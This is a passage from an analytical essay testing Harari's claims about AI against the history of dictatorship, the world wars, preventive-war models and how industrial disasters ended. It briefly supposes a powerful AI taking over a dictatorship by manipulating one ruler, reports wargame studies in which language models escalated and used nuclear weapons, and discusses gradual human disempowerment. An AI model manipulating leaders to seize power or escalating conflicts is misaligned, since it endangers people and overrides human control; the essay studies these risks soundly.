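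Dictators may also fear AI itself. Harari points out that no Roman emperor ever lost power to a democratic revolution, but many lost it to generals, brothers or wives. Of the 303 modern dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings only 32, according to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Harari thinks a powerful AI would be one more insider. To take over a dictatorship, it would only need to manipulate one man, who is probably already paranoid, whereas in the United States it would have to manipulate Congress, the courts and fifty state governments.

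He adds that dictators cannot tolerate a chatbot whose answers they don't control. A Russian model might learn to call the invasion of Ukraine a war, which can send a citizen to prison. China's experience suggests that governments can manage this problem. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and the leading Chinese models avoid or refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. These controls don't always work, particularly when people run the models on their own machines, but they have not stopped China from building some of the best AI in the world.

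The more serious fear is that a dictator could replace his army and secret police with machines. He would want to because, on Svolik's figures, the people around him are the most likely to overthrow him. But he would be safer only if the machines were loyal, and he could not check this himself. He would have to trust the engineers who built and maintained them, who would become the subordinates he had most reason to fear.

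## World war, from industrial causes to war over an AI lead

In July 1914 German leaders worried less about Russia's current army than about how strong new railways and recruits would make it by 1917. A government today could similarly fear what a rival's data centres would later let it do. Harari counts both world wars among the disasters of the industrial age, but industry may only have made wars larger. If industry also made governments more willing to start wars, fear of AI could cause one before any army had learned to use the technology.

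### Larger wars, but not more of them

Railways made the armies of the world wars possible. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested this in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew significantly once trains could carry and supply them. The French Revolution, often credited with creating the mass army, had little effect on how many men states mobilised. In the late twentieth century, missiles and precision-guided bombs made huge armies less useful.

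A single-track railway could carry eight troop trains a day in 1870 and 40 by 1914, according to figures Bruno Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for Britain's National Archives.

Wars did not become more frequent as armies grew. The political scientist Jack Levy found in *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983) that wars between great powers had become rarer since 1495 but much deadlier. Europe had no general war between 1815 and 1914, the century in which most of its great powers industrialised.

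Killing an enormous number of people didn't require industry either. The table compares the world wars with two earlier slaughters, using rough estimates of the world's population at the time.

| War | Estimated deaths | Share of the world's people | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | 4.5–8 million | 0.8–1.4% | 0.03–0.05% |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | 20–30 million | 1.6–2.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
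| First World War | 15–22 million | 0.8–1.2% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Second World War | 60–85 million | 2.6–3.7% | 0.4–0.6% |

The First World War killed about the same share of humanity as the Thirty Years' War, and a smaller share than the Taiping Rebellion, in which a religious movement tried to overthrow China's Qing dynasty. Hunger and disease caused most of the deaths in both earlier wars. Within central Europe, the Thirty Years' War was worse than anything since. The German lands lost perhaps 15 to 35% of their people, compared with about 14% for the Soviet Union in the Second World War.

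The industrial wars stand out more for how quickly they killed people. The First World War killed at several times the yearly rate of the Thirty Years' War, so governments had much less time to see what they had started and stop it.

### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined over the long run, along with most other violence. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Pinker partly attributes the decline to trade, democracy and international organisations. If he is right, societies learned from the industrial wars, which is evidence against premise 4 of Harari's argument, that societies will not learn to use AI well quickly enough.

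Several statisticians and political scientists think it is too early to tell whether war is in decline. A single very large war can kill more people than a century of ordinary ones, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied two thousand years of wars and concluded in 2016 that the largest come so far apart that the peace since 1945 is no evidence of a decline. Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated in 2018 that the present pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could statistically distinguish it from chance.

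Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), looked separately at how often states use force and how deadly the resulting wars become. States used force less often after the Cold War, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow out of control once they began. A commenter on *The puzzle of war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the share of the world's people who die in conflict each year fell by almost half per century between 1400 and 2000. In the same calculation, the year explains only about 8% of the variation, so the trend is weak.

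These findings show that the number of wars cannot settle the matter, but they don't refute Pinker, who never claimed that another huge war was impossible. His case depends on whether the causes of war have changed. Nuclear weapons may be one of the most important changes, and they have existed for only about eighty years.

Uppsala University's conflict data programme recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026), up from 59 in 2023 and 61 in 2024 (*UCDP*, 2025). Conflicts between two states, which had been uncommon for decades, rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. They include the fighting between Iran and Israel and between India and Pakistan.

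The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of them, and massacres in Sudan for much of the rest. The total is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with more than 400 per 100,000 a year in the Second World War, although the wartime figure includes many deaths from hunger and disease that Uppsala does not count. None of these conflicts began over AI, but they mean that AI is arriving while states are becoming more willing to fight one another.

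### Timetables and the fear of Russia

The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the First World War on railway timetables. All the powers believed that whoever mobilised first could strike first. According to a National Archives blog post, every unit had to catch a particular train at a particular hour, which left no room for changes. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia instead of west against France. Moltke refused, saying that the army would arrive as a disorganised crowd. The general who had run the railway section later wrote a book to show that he could have redirected the army.

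So the timetables constrained the generals less than Moltke believed. Derrick treats the railways as a catalyst for the war rather than its cause. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, similarly argues that railways sped up competition between France and Germany without leading directly to war.

Railways mattered more through the arms race. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, describes how the six European great powers raised their military spending by about 50% between 1908 and 1913. Little of the increase went to new weapons, because armies had mostly finished buying modern rifles and field guns. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Governments were paying for more trained men and for ways to get them to the front sooner.

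Russia alarmed Germany most. It had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and gone through a revolution, but good harvests then paid for rearmament. A reform in 1910 allowed it to mobilise faster. In December 1913 Russia agreed with France to build railways that would carry its troops to the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18. On 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, Russia's parliament gave final approval to a large expansion of the army. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so the faster Russia could get its army to the front, the less likely the plan was to work.

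In *War Planning 1914*, Hamilton and Herwig blame the war on decisions by small groups of leaders in each capital, and report that one German leader said it was "now or never". The National Interest's *The Great War* reports that historians now lean towards holding Germany responsible rather than calling the war an accident. But even German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon therefore concludes that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk a war but did not produce it alone. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum, run by a network of historians and political scientists, adds that Germany's late interest in a settlement could have been hard bargaining rather than a commitment to fight.

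There is also good evidence that leaders could have avoided the war. Crises in 1905–06, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 all ended without a general war, although the same powers had the same alliances and much the same railways. Stevenson describes an arms race between 1887 and 1893 that looked just as dangerous and ended in a fairly stable balance.

The war's connection with new technology is clearest in how Europeans misjudged its effect on fighting. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railways all helped defenders, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. The German chancellor expected "a brief storm". This mistake is probably the best support for Harari's view that societies had not yet learned to use industrial technology. Leaders who understood what machine guns would do to advancing infantry would have had less reason to hurry. Observers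 had already seen some of the evidence in the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War, where entrenched defenders killed attackers in huge numbers.

### Oil, land and Hitler

Ignorance explains less about the Second World War, because Hitler set out to conquer eastern Europe. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that British leaders were unsure for much of the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions to find out. By August 1939 they largely knew, and they chose to fight rather than give him what he wanted. Better information therefore made war between Britain and Germany more likely.

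Industry did supply part of the motive for war in Asia. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The Japanese navy had enough oil for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil in the Dutch East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor so that the American fleet could not interfere. Hitler was also in a hurry. He told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany had to fight by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries would by then have caught up in armaments.

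The world wars give mixed evidence for premise 2, that industry was among the causes of the disasters. Industry made both wars far larger and faster. It also made Japan need oil, and it shifted power between states quickly enough to frighten those that expected to fall behind. But Hitler's aims did not come from industry, and before 1914 the great powers had come through several crises like that year's without a general war.

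### Why a declining state may attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want, so in principle the two sides could agree on a division that leaves each better off than a war would. Fearon's explanation is that the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep such a bargain, because once it is stronger it can demand more and nobody can force it to keep the old terms.

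A simple version of his model shows when this leads to war. Two states share something worth 1 a year. The declining state has a chance *p*₁ of winning if it fights now and *p*₂ if it fights next year or later, and the winner keeps everything for good. The cost of war, spread over all later years, is *c*. The state's weight on the future, *d*, is how much it values next year compared with this one. It attacks if:

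(*p*₁ − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*) > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p*₂ − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The left side is the value of fighting now, and dividing by 1 − *d* adds up all the years to come. The right side is the most the state can hope for if it waits. This year its rival can give it everything, worth 1. From next year the rival will offer only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is *p*₂ − *c*, or nothing at all if that number is negative. In these examples *d* is 0.9:

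| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 1.45 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.45 | Yes, just |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 6.85 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

The state in the second row attacks even though it will probably lose, because it expects to be in an even worse position later. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941. In the last row, the state's prospects collapse as they do in the first row, but war would be so destructive that the state prefers to accept the decline.

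A state that would lose little by fighting can decide to attack even if it sees only a small chance that its rival will pull far ahead. Suppose the state in the third row thinks there is a 7% chance of this happening, which would leave it with a 10% chance of winning, and a 93% chance that nothing will change. The value of waiting falls from 6.85 to about 6.47, so it attacks.

That result shows that the model makes states too ready to fight, because it assumes that the stronger rival will take everything it can get. Powell's version lets the declining state make the offers and keep what the two sides save by avoiding war. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, war then requires a much bigger shift in power. When fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage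 points. When fighting would destroy half, no fall is large enough to make it attack. A slow shift is also less likely to cause war, because the two states can revise the bargain a little each year.

Both versions also leave out allies, partial victories and quarrels inside governments. Powell shows separately that a faction in power may choose war because victory would help it keep control, even if the country would be better off at peace. Plenty of states have also declined peacefully. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without going to war. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, though some people urged it to.

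Fearon describes one way of avoiding war, which a country leading in AI could copy. A rising state can give away part of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear. European powers sometimes did this in earlier centuries, when a state that gained territory let its rivals take some as well.

### Fear of a rival's AI

In this model, AI could cause a war if one government believed that another was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That government would expect its chance of winning a war to fall from reasonable to almost nothing, perhaps within a year or two. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument this way and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

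Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they consider three ways such a war could begin, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They judge the chance of war low in absolute terms. They also think a state that already had AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a rival would be to attack to prevent one. The nearest precedent, the American nuclear monopoly, is mildly reassuring.

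The risk of war over AI depends heavily on what leaders believe it can do. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, that a government that expected AI to deliver a decisive advantage might attack even if AI could never deliver one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a set of RAND exercises in which participants played American officials responding to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's work that telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

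Governments will also find it hard to know who is ahead in AI. Companies use their best models internally before they release them, and armies have good reasons to hide what their AI can do. Fearon found the same problem in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders gave themselves an even chance of winning, while the Russians assumed Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them without revealing how it planned to win. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but it had only a handful.

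Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that this uncertain period is the main danger, so faster and more open progress towards AGI could make war less likely. Miles Brundage replies in his own chapter that racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Openness would address Kreps's worry better than speed, because a faster race wouldn't make governments reveal more. In Powell's version of the model, a faster shift in power is also what makes war attractive.

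An attack on an AI programme also need not look like a war. Mueller lists hacking, sabotage and assassination as well as missiles. These carry little risk for the attacker, especially if nobody can prove who did it, so a government might try them even with a small chance of success. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that if they play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other. The danger would then come from escalating retaliation. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

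China may not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. Because the best Chinese open models are only a few months behind, this would take far fewer resources than war.

### Nuclear weapons and hidden code

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect that the two leading AI powers would not fight. Attacking a state that can destroy your cities in return makes no sense, even for a government in rapid decline, as in the last row of the table. AI could change this only if it let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop every weapon the enemy launched.

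Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND collection, thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The defender could make this harder by using decoys or moving missile submarines into large lakes where enemy ships cannot follow. Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in, as Ukraine did with the drones it used to attack airfields deep inside Russia in 2025. The United States cannot safely invade North Korea despite having a vastly larger economy, and he expects that would still be true if America had AGI.

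A later RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), gives some support to the point about decoys. It advises the American military to use AI for both deception and large numbers of weapons, so AI may help armies hide as well as search.

Harari is more pessimistic about cyber weapons. In *Nexus* he argues that nuclear deterrence worked because both sides could be sure of what would happen if they attacked. Cyber weapons are invisible, so a government cannot be sure whether its enemy has planted code that would stop its missiles from launching. It might strike first because it believes it has disabled the enemy's weapons, or because it fears losing its own.

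Uncertainty can also make governments more cautious. Fearon points out that a general who suspects hackers have got into his own systems will doubt whether a complicated attack would work, so he is less likely to start one. That helps only if both sides have the same doubts. If one side could find every weakness in its own systems and exploit the other's, Harari's fear would be more realistic. Keeping nuclear controls off the internet reduces the danger, though it cannot prevent someone from bribing an engineer. For now, the fear of losing nuclear weapons is probably more dangerous than any real ability to disable them, since a frightened government may put its missiles on higher alert.

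### Faster decisions

In 1914, twelve days passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war. Diplomats complained that this was too little time to find a settlement. Armies want AI partly because it saves time, and a commander who expects the enemy to decide within minutes will find it harder to wait for a person to check its output.

Checking a warning can be vital. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket launches.

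Researchers have tested how language models behave in crises of this kind. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries, with eight countries in each game. All five models escalated at times, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises and published the results in 2026. At least one side used a smaller, battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but in games with a deadline it became much more aggressive as the deadline approached.

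These games don't show that AI would start a nuclear war. The models may well have recognised that nobody would die, and the scenarios gave them nuclear weapons and a crisis in which to use them. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national-security experts playing the same game, and found that the two groups broadly agreed but differed clearly on particular decisions. The effect of the deadline is more worrying, because a real crisis would also have one.

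As far as anyone has made public, no government lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Armies do already use it to choose targets:

- **United States:** Maven, a system that began in 2017 as a tool for analysing drone video, now helps officers find and select targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army corps using it could do with about 20 people what had taken about 2,000 in the Iraq war.
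- **Israel:** The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.
- **Ukraine:** Some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

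In the American and Israeli cases a person still approves each target. That protects civilians less if the person has only seconds to decide.

The Ukrainian drones may also make conquest harder. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting will usually favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground. Machine guns also favoured the defender in 1914, but this did not prevent the war, because leaders thought attackers had the advantage. Today's generals at least have several years of evidence from Ukraine.

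### Ding's slower account

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that much of this discussion misunderstands how technology changes the balance of power. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology, rather than with a single invention such as the atomic bomb. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, radio, better submarines and more accurate guns, but it took decades to spread through them. It also raised the output of the factories that supplied the armed forces. The countries that gained most had many engineers and a strong civilian electrical industry.

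Russia is their example of a country that pioneered a technology but lacked the industry to take full advantage of it. Its forces were the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Ding's later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), applies the idea to whole economies. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. Germany led in the most advanced chemistry but gained less from it. On this view, the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most from it, even if it doesn't have the best model.

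If Ding is right, preventive war over AI is much less likely. Suppose a country's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.1 over thirty years. That is a fall of 2 percentage points a year, which is far too small to justify an attack in Powell's model. A rival would also gain little by bombing a few data centres, because the leader's advantage would come from millions of trained workers and thousands of firms.

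The pace in 2026 only partly fits his account. Ordinary people in rich countries have taken up AI in about four years, much faster than they took up electricity. AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, so they don't have to wait for power lines. War has also quickened the pace. Ukraine produced only a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than two million in 2024.

Armies have changed more slowly in other respects. Maven is nine years old, and most soldiers still do their jobs much as they did before it. Ukraine's drones also depend heavily on parts from Chinese factories, as Ding's emphasis on civilian industry would suggest. His theory seems strongest for manufactured weapons and weakest for hacking, where a new model can give an intelligence agency new abilities within days.

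Germany's behaviour in 1914 is a reason not to rely too much on slow diffusion. The Russian railways and regiments that worried Moltke were due to be finished in three or four years, which was soon enough to make German leaders accept a serious risk of war. AI could also shorten the delay. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies spread slowly largely because it takes time to train engineers and reorganise work around them. AI that could do the engineers' work would remove much of that delay, although an army would still have to build the factories, power stations and drones.

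## How the industrial disasters ended, and whether AI leaves time and means to correct course

If AI takes decades to spread, societies will have more time to notice their mistakes and undo them. But ending each of the industrial disasters also required somebody with the power to stop the rulers or to stop obeying them. Much of that power existed because industrial states needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers, and AI might remove that need.

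### What ended each disaster

| Episode | How long it lasted | What ended it | Whose cooperation the rulers lost or never had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi rule, 1933–45 | 12 years | Defeat by the Allies | Foreign armies and factories |
| Great Leap Forward, 1958–61 | About 3 years | Party leaders retreated after mass famine | Other senior officials |
| Soviet communism, 1917–91 | 74 years | Economic decline, then reforms that got out of control | Soldiers, officials and the republics |
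| British rule in India, 1757–1947 | 190 years | Mass resistance and Britain's exhaustion after the war | Indian soldiers, police and taxpayers |
| Portuguese rule in Africa, to 1975 | Centuries | Guerrilla wars, then a coup in Lisbon | Portuguese officers |

Germans could do little to remove Hitler once he had crushed his opponents. Army officers tried to kill him in July 1944 and failed, and the regime fought on until Soviet troops were in Berlin. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allies produced about twice as much as the Axis powers in 1942 and about three times as much in 1944. Other countries therefore needed a much stronger coalition to defeat the regime, and no such coalition would exist if one country had outgrown all the others.

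The Soviet economy had been slowing for years when Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985, and falling oil prices soon made things worse. Hoping to revive the system, Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, and in 1989 he declined to send troops to save the communist governments of eastern Europe. Nationalists in the Soviet republics used the new freedom to lead their republics out of the union. A more ruthless leader might have kept the country together for many more years, as North Korea's leaders have done through far greater hardship.

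China's leaders corrected the Great Leap Forward much faster, but only in part. Liu Shaoqi and others imported grain, returned small private plots to peasants and sent about 20 million city workers back to the countryside. Mao stayed in power and later turned on Liu, who died in detention in 1969.

In the colonies, resistance worked best when the ruling country was already weak. By 1945 Britain owed India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies. In February 1946 about 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied, and British commanders doubted that Indian troops would keep obeying them. Portugal fought rebels in three African colonies for over a decade, until its own officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974 and gave up the colonies.

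One disaster sometimes ended another. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, but it also destroyed Nazism and left Britain too poor to hold India. Nobody could safely rely on war to stop a state with nuclear weapons.

### Why the rich gave others the vote

Democracies also corrected some of industry's harms without collapse or conquest, after giving workers the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked in a 2000 paper why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe agreed to this, since workers could then vote to tax them. They argued that the rich feared revolution, and that promising higher wages or poor relief would not have been enough to prevent it. Workers could threaten revolt only occasionally, for example in a bad harvest year, and the rich could break their promise once the danger had passed. The vote gave workers lasting power to make the rich keep it.

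This is the same problem with promises that Fearon found behind preventive wars, and a simple example shows how it works. Suppose workers have an income of 1 a year and the rich can afford to give them 0.5 more. The rich pay only in years when revolt is a real threat, which happens with probability *q*. As in the earlier war model, *d* is the weight on the future, here 0.9. In a year when workers could revolt, the prospect of such occasional payments is worth as much to them as a steady income of:

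1 + 0.5 × (1 − *d*(1 − *q*))

| Chance of a serious threat each year | Occasional payments are worth | Revolt is worth | The vote is worth | What the rich do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Give workers the vote |
| 90% | 1.46 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Keep paying, without giving up power |
| None, because revolt would fail | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Nothing |

The second row explains why imperial Germany had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state, yet an elected parliament that could not remove the government. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that German workers were a constant threat, so the rich had to keep paying them, which made promises of welfare believable without a transfer of power. The last row matters most for AI. If surveillance and armed robots made revolt hopeless, the rich would not need to offer money or votes.

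There is some good evidence that fear of revolt helped extend the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the Captain Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, the year before Britain's first Reform Act. But the act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men, not to the labourers who had rioted. Fear of revolt is also a less convincing explanation for women's suffrage. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a huge petition, and nobody expected the petitioners to overthrow the government.

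### What mass armies won for workers

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that mass war led to high top rates of income tax, while extending the vote seldom did so by itself. The top American rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and countries that sent large armies into the First World War generally raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that stayed out.

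Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to an argument about fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from the war, the argument went, the owners should give up some of their wealth. Campaigners called this the conscription of wealth. Governments needed money in any case, but they could have raised more of it from ordinary people.

The worst wars of the industrial age also produced some of the reforms that made industrial society bearable, including a wider vote in Britain. Around two fifths of British men could not vote until 1918, when Parliament decided that it could hardly exclude returning soldiers. The act it passed that year also gave the vote to most women over 30.

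Governments did not always reward soldiers for their service, though. More than a million Indians served abroad for Britain in the First World War, and in April 1919 British-led troops shot hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar. Soviet soldiers did most of the fighting against Hitler and then returned to life under Stalin's dictatorship. Soldiers can bargain with a government that needs them, but only if they are able to organise.

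The bargain has already weakened. Scheve and Stasavage think it is harder to argue for taxing the rich when professionals with missiles and precision weapons fight the wars. Armies that relied mainly on drones would weaken the argument further.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this reasoning from soldiers to everybody. The argument has four steps:

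1. Governments build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Companies pay good wages because they need skilled staff.
2. AI that works better and more cheaply than people moves this income to AI companies and the owners of land, energy and chips.
3. Money spent on ordinary people then earns nothing back, and a country that spends heavily on them may fall behind its rivals.
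4. People without wages cannot strike or withhold taxes, and a well-armed government has little reason to fear them.

Drago and Laine give an ancient example of technology shifting power in this way. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. When plentiful iron made it possible to arm many foot soldiers, power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to coal or oil, because it needs immense capital, and a few companies and states are likely to control it.

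Drago and Laine named the problem after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who lives off oil does not need educated taxpayers. But oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

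Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a communist-led rebellion. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler can return to repression once the threat has passed, and AI would help him spot plots and defeat an armed uprising.

Norway is the best counterexample. The fund it built from oil income is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, yet it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite finds that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

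The resource curse is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and concluded in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Even Norway is only a partial test of the argument, because oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue and the country still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers. The rich Gulf states may be a closer match. Their citizens live well on oil money while migrants do much of the work, but those citizens have little say in how their countries are run.

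Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. It was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. If it rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend much less on workers.

### When repression costs less than sharing

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a new economic model that adds machines to the earlier theory about the threat of revolt. In the model, each company automates to save money and ignores that this makes the whole country more unequal. Workers join a revolt if they think enough others will, and a successful revolt permanently takes the owners' capital. A government that serves only the owners can limit automation, repress workers or share the profits with them.

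In the model, repression requires an army and police, which cost a fixed share of output. Sharing gets more expensive as machines take more jobs, because keeping workers content requires larger benefits. Suppose repression costs 10% of output, while keeping workers content costs 4% when few jobs have gone and 15% when most have. The owners will share at first and later switch to repression. In the long run, they end up using repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

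In the older theory, a strong threat of revolt won workers the vote, but here it leads to repression because the owners can pay to make revolt less likely to succeed. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr note that Mexico's government repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while the American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

The model leaves out many reasons why owners might not support a dictatorship. They could lose their property to the dictator, and many have children, friends and customers who would suffer. Owners could also lose money if AI destroys the middle class, because industries with high fixed costs need large numbers of customers, as Saint-Paul (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. Drago and Laine reply that firms could sell to one another and to the very rich, and that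 much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers.

### Losing control without a coup

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument, called gradual disempowerment, that does not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities, a coup or an AI that wants power. They argue that the economy, culture and government serve people tolerably well partly because people do the work in all three. Workers earn wages and choose what to buy, writers and readers decide which ideas spread, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders.

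Competition then rewards anyone who replaces a person with a faster and cheaper AI. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but together they remove the people who kept these systems working for human beings. Losses in one area cause losses in the others. For example, companies with few employees can lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-written media can persuade voters to accept them. Eventually even the people nominally in charge may be unable to change direction.

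Tom Davidson doubts this last step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that when wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are human. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. A few dozen people would probably control the leading companies and governments, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost everything. He guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He also thinks a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond.

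His reply is a strong answer to the idea that all humans lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing. The richest 10% of American households hold nearly 90% of household-owned shares. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. If the government takes their investments, people who live entirely on them have no other income, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

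People can also keep property and office in name after losing the power that came with them. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has no say over them. But English kings lost power abruptly enough to notice. Charles I was executed after Parliament's army defeated him in a civil war, and James II fled when an army invaded at his opponents' invitation. People losing power to AI might also resist before it was too late.

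*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Strikes, new laws or a financial crash could interrupt it. The industrial record suggests that such reactions are likely, though the Captain Swing rioters wrecked hundreds of threshing machines and only delayed their spread.

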